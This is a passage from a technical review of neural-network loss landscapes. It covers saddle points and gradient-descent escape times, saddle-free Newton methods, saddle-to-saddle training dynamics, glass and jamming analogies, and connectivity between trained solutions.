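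The curve still shows that the number of downward-curving directions falls with the loss during training, in both linear and nonlinear networks. This describes the region that training passes through, which is arguably more relevant to training than a list of critical points. But it cannot rule out descent reaching a minimum at high loss, because the points on the curve are not places where descent stops.

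Kinks in the loss are a further obstacle for ReLU networks, the type used in the spin-glass derivation. A minimum can lie at a kink, where the gradient is undefined, as the minimum of |x| does at zero. Such a network can have bad minima but no critical points for a search to find. Frye and colleagues report that their methods performed even worse on ReLU networks than on smooth ones.

### Other ways of searching

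Some methods avoid gradient-flat points by working differently. A homotopy method begins with an equation whose solution is known and gradually changes it into the one to be solved. For example, one can follow the solutions of

(1 − t)(w − a) + t∇L(w) = 0

as t goes from 0 to 1. At t = 0 the only solution is w = a, the chosen starting point, and at t = 1 every solution is a critical point of the loss.

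Coetzee and Stonick (1996), in *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem*, used a homotopy method that can produce many critical points one after another. On two small test problems, including exclusive-or, they found large numbers of critical points, with far more saddles than local minima. This supports the first part of the spin-glass argument but does not show that the minima have nearly equal losses. Symmetry can also inflate such counts, typically by a factor of eight for two hidden tanh units.

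According to Frye and colleagues, Coetzee and Stonick also found that a basic version of Newton's method, with a fixed step size, often failed to converge when applied to a neural network's loss. They reported this 18 years before Dauphin and colleagues based their search on a version of the method.

The loss landscape for exclusive-or depends strongly on the network. In *Classification of all Stationary Points on a Neural Network Error Surface*, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers proved that every critical point is either a minimum with zero error or a saddle for a network with one hidden unit and direct connections from the inputs to the output. Kolen and Pollack trained a different network, with nine weights, on the same four examples, but often saw training fail. Training can fail often even when few critical points are minima, because a single bad minimum can trap many runs.

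Homotopy methods have their own problem with large networks. Where the Hessian has zero eigenvalues, the solutions can form a surface instead of a path, leaving the method with no unique direction to follow. Adding a penalty with a different random strength for each weight removes the zero eigenvalues but also changes the loss. Frye and colleagues note that this limits what researchers can infer about the original network, especially if it has far more weights than the data require.

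Another approach comes from chemical physics, where David Wales and others study how molecules move between stable arrangements. Their eigenvector-following methods start at a known minimum and climb along a few chosen directions while descending along all the others. Climbing along one direction leads to a saddle of index 1, a pass between two valleys. Wales and colleagues have applied these methods to neural networks. Frye and colleagues explain that these methods mainly find saddles of low index and must start from a minimum. This makes them better suited to measuring the barriers between minima than to testing a curve that covers critical points of every index.

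## How gradient descent behaves near saddle points

If gradient descent got stuck at high-loss saddles, the low minima of a spin-glass landscape could not explain why different training runs reach similar losses. Dauphin and colleagues concluded that these saddles "pose a severe problem for training neural networks", while Choromanska and colleagues expected descent to get past them. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) supported the second view with a theorem in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, and wrote that saddles are "of little concern for the gradient method". Much of the disagreement is about time, since descent may be certain to leave a saddle eventually but still spend most of a training run near it.

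### How long an escape takes

Suppose the loss has curvature −γ in one direction at a saddle, and let y be the distance from the saddle in that direction. The slope is −γy, so each step of size η multiplies y by 1 + ηγ. Growing from a small offset δ to size 1 therefore takes

ln(1/δ) / ln(1 + ηγ) steps.

For η = 0.1 this gives:

| Curvature | Steps from an offset of 10⁻⁶ | Steps from an offset of 10⁻¹² |
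|---|---|---|
| −1 | 145 | 290 |
| −0.1 | 1,390 | 2,780 |
| −0.01 | 13,800 | 27,600 |

Starting a million times closer to the saddle only doubles the escape time, but making the negative curvature a hundred times weaker makes the escape almost a hundred times longer. Larger steps would shorten the escape, but the directions that curve upwards limit the step size. On a quadratic function, gradient descent diverges once the step size η exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature.

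Flat directions do not keep gradient descent near a saddle if other directions lead steeply down. Dauphin and colleagues expected plateaus around high saddles because the semicircle of eigenvalues has many values near zero there. In the spherical spin glass with p = 3, however, the most negative eigenvalue at a typical saddle is about −4.9 at energy 0, −1.9 at energy −1 and −0.1 at energy −1.6, just above the threshold. With the same step size and an offset of 10⁻⁶, descent takes about 35, 80 and 1,400 steps to escape these saddles. In this model, the high saddles are easy to leave and the slow ones are near the bottom, where a delay matters least. Escape could be slower in neural networks, since most of their Hessian eigenvalues are close to zero.

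### Three theorems about strict saddles

A saddle is strict if its Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. Lee and colleagues prove that gradient descent has probability zero of converging to any given strict saddle, under three conditions:

- The function has continuous second derivatives, and its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved.
- The step size is constant and less than 1/L.
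- The starting point comes from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.

The proof starts with a small neighbourhood of the saddle. The points there from which descent stays close and converges all lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, like the line y = 0 for x² − y², so they have zero volume. When the step size is below 1/L, each step is a smooth, reversible map, so tracing the surface back through any number of steps still gives a set with zero volume. Every starting point that leads to the saddle lies in one of these sets.

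Lee and colleagues point out that the random functions used by Choromanska and colleagues have only strict saddles, so the theorem covers them. The original argument can rule out all saddles at once only if they are countable, but the critical points of network losses usually form continuous families. Panageas and Piliouras (2016) removed this restriction in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*. According to *Block Coordinate Descent Only Converge to Minimizers* (2017), they also showed that the bound on the gradient need not hold everywhere, as long as descent stays within some convex region. The theorem still does not cover losses with kinks, such as those of ReLU networks.

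The theorem also does not limit the number of steps. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) constructed a smooth function of d variables on which gradient descent from a random point in a cube takes a number of steps exponential in d. The function has 2^d equivalent minima, and every path to one of them passes d saddles in turn. While descent is slowed near one saddle, it moves closer to the set of points from which it would converge to the next saddle.

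Escape times grow quickly in their simplest example, where a coordinate that is escaping grows by half at each step and one that has yet to escape shrinks by half. If the first escape takes 10 steps, the second coordinate shrinks by a factor of 2¹⁰ in that time and then takes about 17 steps to grow back. The third shrinks for all 27 steps and takes about 46 to grow back. By the same calculation, the tenth escape takes about 50,000 steps and the twentieth about a billion.

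*Notes on Worst-case Inefficiency of Gradient Descent Even in R^2* (Zuo, 2020) constructs a slow case with only two variables, so the slowness does not require high dimension. Du and colleagues' function is so slow because descent has to pass its saddles one after another. In the sum of cosines, all the coordinates escape at once, so the delay stays short. Nobody has shown that network losses force descent through a long, slow sequence of saddles like the one in Du and colleagues' function.

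Adding a little noise to gradient descent removes the exponential delay. In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) analysed a version of gradient descent that occasionally adds a small random displacement when the gradient is small. The points around a strict saddle from which descent gets stuck form a thin band, and a random displacement is very unlikely to land in it. With this noise, each escape in Du and colleagues' example takes about as long as the one before.

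Jin and colleagues' guarantee is for reaching a point where

|∇f| ≤ ε and the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is at least −√(ρε),

where ρ limits how fast the Hessian can change. The number of steps grows as 1/ε², which is also the rate for merely finding a small gradient, times a factor of about (ln d)⁴. Going from a thousand weights to a billion multiplies that factor by at most 81. An earlier guarantee by Ge and colleagues grew at least as fast as d⁴, which would mean a factor of 10²⁴.

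The guarantee allows descent to stop at a saddle if the downward curvature is weak enough. With ρ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, this includes the saddle with curvature −0.01 that took 13,800 steps to leave without noise. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) extends the method to stochastic gradients, with a number of steps that grows as 1/ε⁴, but it also adds noise beyond that already in the gradients. The noise from estimating the gradient on a few examples may be weak in the direction that leads away from the saddle. Lee and colleagues note that such noise often lacks the large variance in every direction that earlier proofs required.

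The theorems support the claim that gradient descent does not end at strict saddles with high loss. They don't show how good the final minimum is, so the claim that all the remaining endpoints have similar losses needs separate evidence.

### Degenerate saddles

At a degenerate saddle, the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. If it also has no negative eigenvalue, the saddle is not strict, and gradient descent can converge to it. The simplest example is f(x) = x³, which slopes upwards on both sides of zero. From a positive starting point, descent with small steps moves towards zero and never passes it. These starting points have positive volume, so Lee and colleagues' conclusion fails here.

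Jin and colleagues' guarantee still holds for functions with degenerate saddles, but it is much less useful because it counts such a saddle as a satisfactory place to stop. A random displacement may well restart descent, but their theorem does not bound how long this takes. No efficient method is likely to work in every case, because finding points that meet conditions on the first four derivatives is NP-hard, as Oldewage, Clarke and Hernández-Lobato (2023) recall in *Series of Hessian-Vector Products for Tractable Saddle-Free Newton Optimisation of Neural Networks*. Degenerate saddles can also cause long delays of a different kind from Du and colleagues' exponential delay, which can occur without them.

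Deep networks have degenerate saddles where all weights are zero. For linear networks, *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) shows that a critical point is a strict saddle unless the product of the weight matrices is the best matrix of its rank. The zero matrix is trivially the best of rank zero, so this result does not rule out a degenerate saddle at the origin.

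Suppose several weights in a row all start at the same small value s and the target is 1. With two weights, the loss ½(s² − 1)² makes s grow at a rate of about s. With three the rate is about s², and with four it is about s³. From s = 0.001 with steps of 0.1, these leading terms give:

| Weights in a row | Steps to reach size 1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 70 |
| 3 | about 10,000 |
| 4 | about 5 million |

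Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, prove the corresponding law for networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. Suppose the first r layers start with weights of scale ε and the rest start at ordinary scale. As ε shrinks, the escape time does not grow for r = 1, grows as ln(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows as ε^−(r−2) for r of 3 or more. The number of layers with small initial weights determines how fast the escape time grows, and the total depth affects only the constant factor. The theorem assumes that the target has some linear correlation with the inputs, and a weaker correlation makes every escape proportionally slower.

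Gradient descent is delayed for a long time near the origin mainly because several layers start with very small weights. Kolen and Pollack attributed the good results of 1986 to small initial weights, but starting this way causes longer delays as networks become deeper.

### The saddle-free Newton method

Dauphin and colleagues proposed a different remedy for slow escapes, which uses the curvature. Near a saddle, let v be the distance along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue λ. The slope is λv, and the three methods move as follows:

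| Method | Change in v | Effect when λ is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | −ηλv | Moves away, slowly if λ is small |
| Newton's method | −v | Jumps to the saddle |
| Saddle-free Newton | −λv/\|λ\| | Doubles the distance from the saddle |

Saddle-free Newton divides the slope along each eigenvector by the absolute value of its eigenvalue, so it keeps the scaling of Newton's method but always moves downhill. An offset of 10⁻⁶ grows to 1 in 20 steps at any negative curvature, including the one where gradient descent needed 13,800 steps. In matrix form the step is −|H|⁻¹∇L, where |H| is the Hessian with each eigenvalue replaced by its absolute value.

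Using absolute values was an older idea, but Dauphin and colleagues justified it in a way that also applies far from saddles. They approximate the loss as a sloping plane, which ignores curvature. For a step Δ, the resulting error is at most ½Δᵀ|H|Δ, where |H| is the same absolute-value matrix. The step that goes furthest down the plane while keeping this bound within a fixed limit has the same direction as the saddle-free step, though its length may differ.

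They compared saddle-free Newton with stochastic gradient descent and a damped Newton method on small networks trained on 10 × 10 images. All three did about equally well on the smallest networks, but saddle-free Newton reached clearly lower training errors on the larger ones. For bigger problems, they restricted each search to a subspace chosen to contain the directions of strongest curvature.

They used 500 such directions to train an autoencoder with seven hidden layers on full-size MNIST images. Stochastic gradient descent stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. Switching to saddle-free Newton lowered the error to 0.57, below the previous best of 0.69 from another second-order method. They also trained a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, with 120 hidden units to predict the next character in a text. Progress again stalled under stochastic gradient descent and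 resumed after the switch.

### Was the stall at a saddle?

These results show that the networks had not reached the lowest error available to them, but not that a saddle was the obstacle. Saddle-free Newton also speeds up movement along directions with weak upward curvature. At a curvature of +0.01, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 needs about 4,600 steps to cover 99 per cent of the distance to the bottom of a quadratic valley, while saddle-free Newton covers the whole distance in one. A long, gently sloping valley could therefore produce the same stall and recovery.

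Dauphin and colleagues tried a damped, truncated Newton method on the recurrent network, without much success. This is some evidence that downward curvature mattered, but damping also slows movement in the flat directions. It adds a constant to every eigenvalue, large enough to outweigh the most negative one. With a constant of 1, a direction of curvature 0.01 gets only about 1 per cent of its full Newton step. The point reached by saddle-free Newton had fewer negative eigenvalues, but this number usually falls as the loss falls during training, even at points that are not critical. Dauphin and colleagues wrote only that the recurrent network was "possibly around a saddle point".

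Negative eigenvalues are common in ordinary training too. Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019), in *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, trained a convolutional network with 3.3 million weights on MNIST and searched along individual eigenvectors for the step that reduced the loss most. For positive eigenvalues, the best step size was close to 1/λ, as Newton's method assumes. For negative ones, it had no clear relation to 1/|λ|, the scaling that saddle-free Newton uses. The quadratic approximation has no minimum in those directions, so it must break down, and it does so quickly.

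Alain and colleagues found that the single direction offering the largest reduction in loss was one of negative curvature, but there were so many more directions of positive curvature that together they offered more. They could compute only the most extreme eigenvalues, and they studied one network in detail. The possible reduction along negative directions hardly changed during training, which suggests that the optimiser made little use of them. *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (2022) likewise reports that directions of negative curvature allow substantial reductions in loss even after training. If so, networks that people regard as trained have often not reached a minimum, and comparing their final losses does not show how the minima compare.

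Saddle-free Newton did not come into wide use because it takes too much computation. For a network with a million weights, the Hessian has a trillion entries, and *Saddle-free Hessian-free Optimization* (2015) named computation as the method's main problem. Oldewage and colleagues later tested an exact version on a data set small enough to allow it. It eventually reached the best training loss in their first comparison, but it made slower progress than two established methods, Adam and KFAC, even when they counted steps instead of time. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight based on its recent gradients, while KFAC uses a curvature matrix with no negative eigenvalues. KFAC's speed suggests that much of the benefit of second-order methods comes from handling upward curvature well.

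Oldewage and colleagues also built an approximation that scales to larger networks. It was not the best method on any of their three larger image data sets, and they concluded that their results support the widespread use of Adam. *Nonlinear discretizations and Newton's method* (2025) describes exact-Hessian methods as still "a rarity in machine learning". Theorists continue to develop the idea, and *Wasserstein Saddle-Free Newton* (2026) adapts it to problems where the unknown is a probability distribution.

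### Training from saddle to saddle

In some networks there is no doubt that saddles cause the plateaus. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the training dynamics of certain deep linear networks exactly in 2014 and found long plateaus separated by sudden improvements. The linear autoencoder with 20 inputs and 10 hidden units shows why. Let each λ, the variation of the data along a principal direction, be half the one before, starting from ½. When the weights are small, the part of the network that reproduces a given direction grows at a rate proportional to its λ. Growth from 10⁻⁶ to size 1 then takes a time of about 13.8/λ in suitable units, so the network learns the directions one at a time:

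| Directions learned | Approximate time | Loss | Index of the critical point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.000 | 200 |
| 1 | 28 | 0.500 | 171 |
| 1 and 2 | 55 | 0.250 | 144 |
| 1 to 3 | 111 | 0.125 | 119 |
| 1 to 9 | 7,100 | 0.002 | 11 |
| 1 to 10 (global minimum) | 14,100 | 0.001 | 0 |

This network has 616,666 families of critical points, but training passes close to only ten families of saddles before it reaches the minimum. The other 616,655 have almost no influence on the loss curve. Different random starts give nearly the same curve because the data determine the order and timing of the stages, regardless of how many saddles there are. The time to learn a direction depends on the logarithm of the initial weight along it, so halving that weight delays learning by only 5 per cent.

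*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this account to convolutional and attention-based networks. A unit in the paper can be a hidden neuron, a convolutional filter or an attention head, which selects the parts of the input to combine. The paper builds on the fact that critical points of a narrow network reappear in a wider one. Two units with identical weights also receive identical gradients, so they stay identical throughout training and the network keeps behaving like a narrower one. In a typical transition, training leaves a saddle where the network acts as if it had h units, follows a path on which it acts as if it had h + 1, and slows down near the next saddle.

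Zhang and colleagues find two reasons why units or directions emerge separately. The data separate them in linear networks, as in the autoencoder, and the initial weights separate them in a simplified form of attention. Growth in the attention model resembles dv/dt = v², which strongly favours the unit that starts largest. If one unit starts at 0.002 and another at 0.001, the second has only reached about 0.002 when the first reaches 1.

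Because of these mechanisms, width affects the two kinds of network differently, as Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Adding attention heads shortens the plateaus, because the largest initial values are then closer together. Adding units to a linear network has little effect once it has enough to learn every direction. Making all the data directions equally strong removes every plateau but the first in the linear network, while some later ones remain with attention.

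Zhang and colleagues' analysis of the dynamics is partly heuristic, covers only two-layer networks, and does not apply to every activation function. Small tanh networks first grow along one direction, but this does not keep them on a path where they act like a single unit, so they probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general. Rawal and DeWeese similarly find that in deep smooth networks with one output, several features of the target begin to emerge together during the first escape. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot prove in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that the best direction of escape from the origin in these networks is dominated by one component in the deeper layers. They suggest that later stages follow the same pattern.

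The size of the initial weights matters most for ordinary training. As it increases, the plateaus become shorter and training passes further from the saddles. Zhang and colleagues conclude that networks with large random initial weights generally do not train from saddle to saddle. The same network, with the same landscape and critical points, can therefore have a loss curve shaped by a few saddles or one that shows no sign of them.

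The choice of optimiser can have the same effect. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies Muon, a recent optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model. Muon rescales each update to a weight matrix so that the update is equally strong in all its directions. When a simplified version of Muon trains linear networks, all directions grow at the same rate and training does not pass near the saddles.

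This is faster, but it can lead to a different solution. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats, using only 14 of the 49 possible pairs. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent and the simplified Muon both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the network trained with stochastic gradient descent gave correct answers for the pairs left out of training.

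## Training dynamics of networks compared with those of glasses

Physicists can often recognise a glass by measuring how it changes over time, without counting its critical points. They can make the same measurements on a neural network, because a computer can record every weight throughout training. This lets them test directly whether real networks behave like the spherical spin glass that Choromanska and colleagues compared them with.

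### Age and displacement

In the standard experiment, called a quench, physicists suddenly cool a system from a high temperature and watch it relax. Training resembles a quench because the initial weights are independent of the data and slightly noisy gradient descent then lowers the loss. The energy of an ordinary liquid approaches its final value exponentially, while that of a glass falls much more slowly, as a power of time or even of the logarithm of time, so physicists plot energy against the logarithm of time.

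They also measure how far the system moves. For a network with M weights, the mean-square displacement is

Δ(t_w, t_w + t) = (1/M) Σ (wᵢ(t_w + t) − wᵢ(t_w))².

Here t_w is the age of the system when the measurement begins, and t is the time since then. In equilibrium the displacement depends only on t, but in a glass it also depends on t_w, because aging slows the system down.

In the spherical spin glass with p = 3, the curves for different ages coincide at first and then plateau while the system stays close to one place. Older systems take longer to leave the plateau.

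Aging alone does not show that a landscape has barriers, because descent can age even in a bowl with a single minimum. Suppose the bowl has very many directions, with curvatures λ spread evenly from 0 to 1, and descent starts at the same distance from the minimum along each of them. With very small steps, each distance shrinks as e^(−λt), so descent finishes with the steep directions first and has only the flat ones left. At late times the loss falls as 1/t². The mean-square displacement, measured from the system's position at a given age, reaches half its final value after a further time of about 3.6 times that age. This takes about 360 units of time at age 100 and about 3,600 at age 1,000.

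Aging in the spin glass after a quench similarly comes from nearly flat directions. The spin glass also has real barriers, but most simulations are far too short to cross them.

### Four networks and a spin glass

Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, used these measurements to compare two explanations of why training works. In one, the landscape is rough but its traps are low enough to be harmless. In the other, large networks have no bad traps at all. They trained four networks by stochastic gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, in most cases long after the network had classified every training example correctly:

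- A "toy model" with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units. (The article gives it 300 million weights, but with colour images of 32 × 32 pixels as input it has about 30 million.)
- A fully connected network with about 90,000 weights.
- A small convolutional network with about 60,000 weights.
- ResNet18, a residual network with about 20 million weights.

All four networks went through similar stages. At first the loss barely changed. Then it fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, so each tenfold increase in the number of steps lowered it by about the same amount. The networks aged during this stage. Finally the loss came close to zero and its decline slowed sharply.

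In the last stage, the displacement depended on age only through changes in the strength of the gradient noise, which Baity-Jesi and colleagues corrected for by dividing by the variance of the gradients across examples. The weights diffused, with a mean-square displacement roughly proportional to time, as if wandering along the floor of a valley.

They also trained a version of the toy model with only ten hidden units, which behaved quite differently:

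| | Spin glass, p = 3 | Large networks | Ten hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final energy or loss | Above the lowest value | Close to zero, the lowest value | Levels off above zero |
| Aging | Continues | Stops near zero loss | Present |
| Displacement curves at short times | Coincide for all ages, then reach a plateau | Do not coincide during aging, no plateau | Coincide for different ages |

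Baity-Jesi and colleagues conclude that the large networks did not cross any large barriers. A spin glass with as many spins as these networks have weights would need an exponentially long time to get from its threshold energy to the bottom, whereas the networks reached the bottom in a long but ordinary training run. They attribute the slowing to a growing number of flat directions. They did not measure curvature, but Sagun and colleagues had found that most Hessian eigenvalues of large networks are close to zero. The toy model provides further support because it also aged, even though Freeman and Bruna had proved that networks of this type have no barriers if the hidden layer is large enough.

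The evidence for the last stage is weaker in the biggest networks. The ResNet18 run was too short to reach it fully. In deeper residual networks the weights diffused at the expected rate, but the correction for noise worked less well. These experiments also cover only the part of the landscape that training visits, so high barriers could exist elsewhere.

### The network with ten hidden units

Baity-Jesi and colleagues trained the small network, which had about 31,000 weights, on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with a batch size of 100 and a learning rate of 0.1. They interpret its displacement curves as a possible sign that it got trapped in bad local minima. From the contrast with larger networks, they conjecture a phase transition between an easy phase, in which networks have more than enough weights and bad minima play no role, and a hard phase, in which the landscape is rough and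 the dynamics are glassy.

The loss curve alone does not show that the small network was trapped. Ten hidden units may be unable to fit 50,000 images, in which case the global minimum is also above zero. The displacement curves are better evidence, but they come from one network on one data set.

If the conjecture is right, the comparison with spin glasses applies best to small networks that train badly, although it was originally used to explain why large networks train well.

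### Networks at a fixed temperature

The noise in stochastic gradient descent changes as the weights move, which makes comparison with physical systems difficult. Kerr Winter and Janssen (2025), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, therefore trained each network with stochastic gradient descent until it reached a basin, then switched to Langevin dynamics, in which a temperature sets the noise. They compared the results with structural glasses, such as window glass, in which the positions of the particles are disordered.

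The study trained about ten thousand networks with six hidden layers of 30 to 82 units to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, using ten numbers that summarised each image. Without weight decay, the final loss fell from about 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁰ once a network had more than about 0.18 weights per training image. Weight decay produced a second transition. A strong penalty shrank all the weights to zero, as if the landscape were a simple bowl, but below a strength of about 0.03, networks found other solutions with a range of losses. Random functions in a confining bowl change similarly as the bowl becomes less steep.

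As a glass cools, its relaxation time grows sharply and appears to diverge at a temperature above zero. Kerr Winter and Janssen found no such divergence in any of their networks. In small networks and networks with weight decay, the relaxation time stopped depending on temperature once the noise was weak, because the slope of the loss drove the motion. In large networks without weight decay, it remained inversely proportional to temperature, as expected on a plateau where only noise moves the weights.

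The plateau was flat partly because of the squared hinge loss. Once every example clears the required margin, this loss is exactly zero and stays zero after any small change to the weights. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so training can keep lowering it by increasing the weights.

The displacement curves showed no sign of trapping followed by escape, even in small networks. This seems to conflict with the interpretation of the network with ten hidden units, although the two studies used different architectures, losses and kinds of noise. Kerr Winter and Janssen suggest that basins in a network's landscape have complicated shapes and no typical size, so the weights would not get stuck at any particular distance.

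Kerr Winter and Janssen found that, at low temperature, small networks and networks with weight decay aged, but large networks without weight decay did not. Baity-Jesi and colleagues did see aging in large networks, but only while the loss was still falling. Kerr Winter and Janssen began measuring after that stage, so the results are compatible.

Some of the reported similarities are less informative. The share of weights that had not moved beyond a small distance fell roughly as t^(−0.48), close to the power of −0.5 in a simplified theory of structural glasses, but weights that diffuse freely and independently also give −0.5. More surprisingly, at low temperature the weights often separated into a mobile group and one that hardly moved, as particles in a glass do.

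### Jamming

In *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018) compare networks with packings of particles, another kind of disordered system. At low density the particles can be arranged without overlapping, so the energy is zero. Above a critical density some must overlap, and the packing jams into a solid. An overlap of size Δ adds ½Δ² to the energy. The squared hinge loss has the same form, with Δ measuring how far an example falls short of the required margin. Fitting an example corresponds to separating two particles, and the number of examples per weight corresponds to the density.

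The analogy leads to a simple counting argument. Take a network with N weights and P examples, of which N_Δ still fall short of the margin. Apart from a factor of 1/P, the Hessian is

Σ ∇Δ∇Δᵀ + Σ Δ∇²Δ,

where both sums run over the N_Δ unsatisfied examples. This is the same decomposition that Pennington and Bahri used. The first sum has at most N_Δ non-zero eigenvalues, so it is flat in at least N − N_Δ directions. Suppose that a fraction C₀ of the second sum's eigenvalues are negative. If N − N_Δ and C₀N add up to more than N, the two sets of directions must have some direction in common, and the loss curves downwards along it. A minimum with positive loss therefore needs at least C₀N unsatisfied examples. Since there are only P examples in total, such a minimum is possible only if

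N ≤ P/C₀.

For example, with 3,000 weights, 1,000 examples and C₀ = ½, the first sum is flat in at least 2,000 directions and the second curves downwards in 1,500. The two sets must share at least 500 directions, so the point is not a minimum.

Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, report that C₀ is about 0.5 for ReLU networks and 0.43 for tanh networks at the end of training. ReLU networks need a correction because kinks in the loss can stabilise a minimum. Near the transition, kinks stabilised between 21 and 25 per cent of the directions, which leaves a bound of about N = 4P.

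This is not a theorem, because the value of C₀ comes from experiments and the argument assumes that the output stays sensitive to nearly all the weights. That assumption fails where all the weights are zero and at several of the bad minima that theorists have constructed, such as those where all the hidden units are identical. Spigler and colleagues found that, with a suitable initialisation, sensitivity was lost only through the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units. The argument can therefore explain why training avoids bad minima even when they exist.

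The bound is also very loose for images. For the 60,000 digits that Kerr Winter and Janssen used, the bound is 240,000 weights, but their networks began to fit the data with about 11,000. Some of their larger networks failed to reach zero loss, depending on the initial weights. This does not contradict the bound, since even the largest had fewer than 35,000 weights.

Geiger and colleagues found that the transition depended on the number of weights and hardly at all on depth. They liken networks to packings of ellipses rather than spheres. Spheres jam when there are as many contacts as ways for the particles to move, but ellipses and networks can jam with fewer contacts, which leaves some directions completely flat at the transition. Close to the transition, the numbers of examples that just met or just missed the margin followed power laws. In physics, such laws accompany a hierarchical landscape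 and sudden rearrangements, so networks that can only just fit their data may well resemble glasses.

In the jamming explanation of easy training, bad minima disappear because there are too few examples to constrain the weights, so a high dimension is not enough if the data set grows along with the network. The spin-glass derivation cannot reproduce this dependence on data set size, because the ratio of weights to examples has no effect in it.

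### Paths between separately trained networks

*The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) describes how Draxler and colleagues and Garipov and colleagues independently found paths between trained networks in 2018 along which the loss was almost constant. If training ended in isolated valleys, the loss should rise along any path between them. One of the networks had 164 layers and was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. The straight line between two of its solutions crossed a barrier, but a bent path avoided it.

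The function (x² + y² − 1)² shows how a path without a barrier can connect two minima even when the straight line between them crosses one. Its minima form a circle. The straight line from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) passes through the centre, where the function is 1, while the route around the circle stays at 0.

The paths can be as simple as two straight segments, according to *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019). *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes* (2024) supports this with experiments and theory for typical minima of networks with enough spare weights. *Model Merging* (2026) notes that Draxler and colleagues' paths were essentially flat in both training and test loss.

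In the spherical spin glass, the energy barrier around the deepest minimum grows in proportion to N, so noise takes exponentially long to carry the system over it. But the barrier could be as little as 0.2 per cent of the minimum's depth for p = 3 and 2 per cent for p = 10. Finding a nearly flat path between a network's solutions therefore does not rule out a landscape of this kind. How barriers change with size is stronger evidence. In the spin glass, the lower bound on the barrier stays the same share of the depth as N grows. Freeman and Bruna, whose work Baity-Jesi and colleagues summarise, found paths between solutions along which the loss rose less in larger networks.

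Theory supports the idea of connected valleys, but only for some networks. Huang and Deng cite Nguyen's proof that, in deep networks with piecewise-linear units and sufficiently many weights, all the weight settings with a loss at or below any chosen level form one connected set. This rules out isolated bad valleys, because the settings at or below the loss of such a valley's lowest point would include both that point and the global minimum, with no path between them. But *Explaining Landscape Connectivity* constructs a two-layer network with more weights than it needs in which low-loss paths do not connect all the best solutions. The explanation for connected valleys must therefore involve the kind of solution that training finds.

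One such property is that a trained network may still work after losing half its units. Take two networks, A and B, with one hidden layer and a loss that is convex in the output, and suppose each works with half its units once their outgoing weights have been rescaled. One can then go from A to B in four steps:

1. Reduce the outgoing weights of A's spare half to zero while rescaling those of the other half.
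2. Give the idle units the incoming weights of B's useful half. This has no effect on the output.
3. Gradually transfer the outgoing weights from A's half to B's.
4. Turn the units that are now idle into the rest of B.

In the third step the output moves in a straight line from A's output to B's, so the loss never exceeds the larger of A's and B's losses. The other steps stay within the same bound for similar reasons. The path ends at a network identical to B except possibly for the order of its units.

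The loss along a straight line between two networks' weights depends on the order of their hidden units. In *Exploring Loss Landscapes through the Lens of Spin Glass Theory*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) swapped some of the hidden units in trained networks. The swapped network computes the same function as the original, but the loss rose along the straight line between them, and rose further with more swaps. Halfway along the line, two swapped units both have the average of their original weights, so they are identical and the network has lost the difference between them.

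Much of the apparent barrier between separate solutions may arise because their units are in different orders. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that once the units are put in matching order, the straight line between two solutions has practically no barrier. Huang and Deng report that Ainsworth and colleagues largely confirmed this. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) relates the number of separate pieces in the set of minima to the network's symmetries, under certain conditions.

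Huang and Deng conclude that the landscape is better described as "percolating wide valleys" than as separate basins. On this view, runs reach similar losses because they end at different places in essentially the same valley, and there are no isolated minima to count. But the experiments connected only solutions that training had found, so they do not rule out bad minima that training rarely reaches.

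### Spin-glass physics as a measuring tool

Most recent work that draws on spin glasses uses them to measure or analyse networks instead of assuming that the loss is a spin-glass energy. Li (2025), in *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks*, builds a spin glass from a single trained network. Each unit becomes a spin that is either up or down, and the weights become the strengths of the interactions between spins, whereas the derivation by Choromanska and colleagues treats the weights as the spins.

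Li draws 1,000 random states of this system at each of a range of temperatures and measures how similar they are. At low temperature, states from trained networks resemble one another more than those from untrained ones. In one experiment the similarity began to rise only after training loss and test accuracy had levelled off, so it can be used to detect changes that are not visible in either of those measures. But it describes patterns of activity in one fixed network and is not direct evidence about minima of the loss.

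Liao and colleagues trained the same network up to 200 times and measured the distances between the resulting weights. With 512 or 1,024 hidden units, the distribution of distances had several separate peaks, which they compare to the grouping of low-energy states in some spin glasses. The peaks appeared with Adam but not with stochastic gradient descent, so the landscape alone cannot explain them. The peaks also might not reflect separate valleys, since groups of runs whose weights differ in overall size would produce several peaks too.

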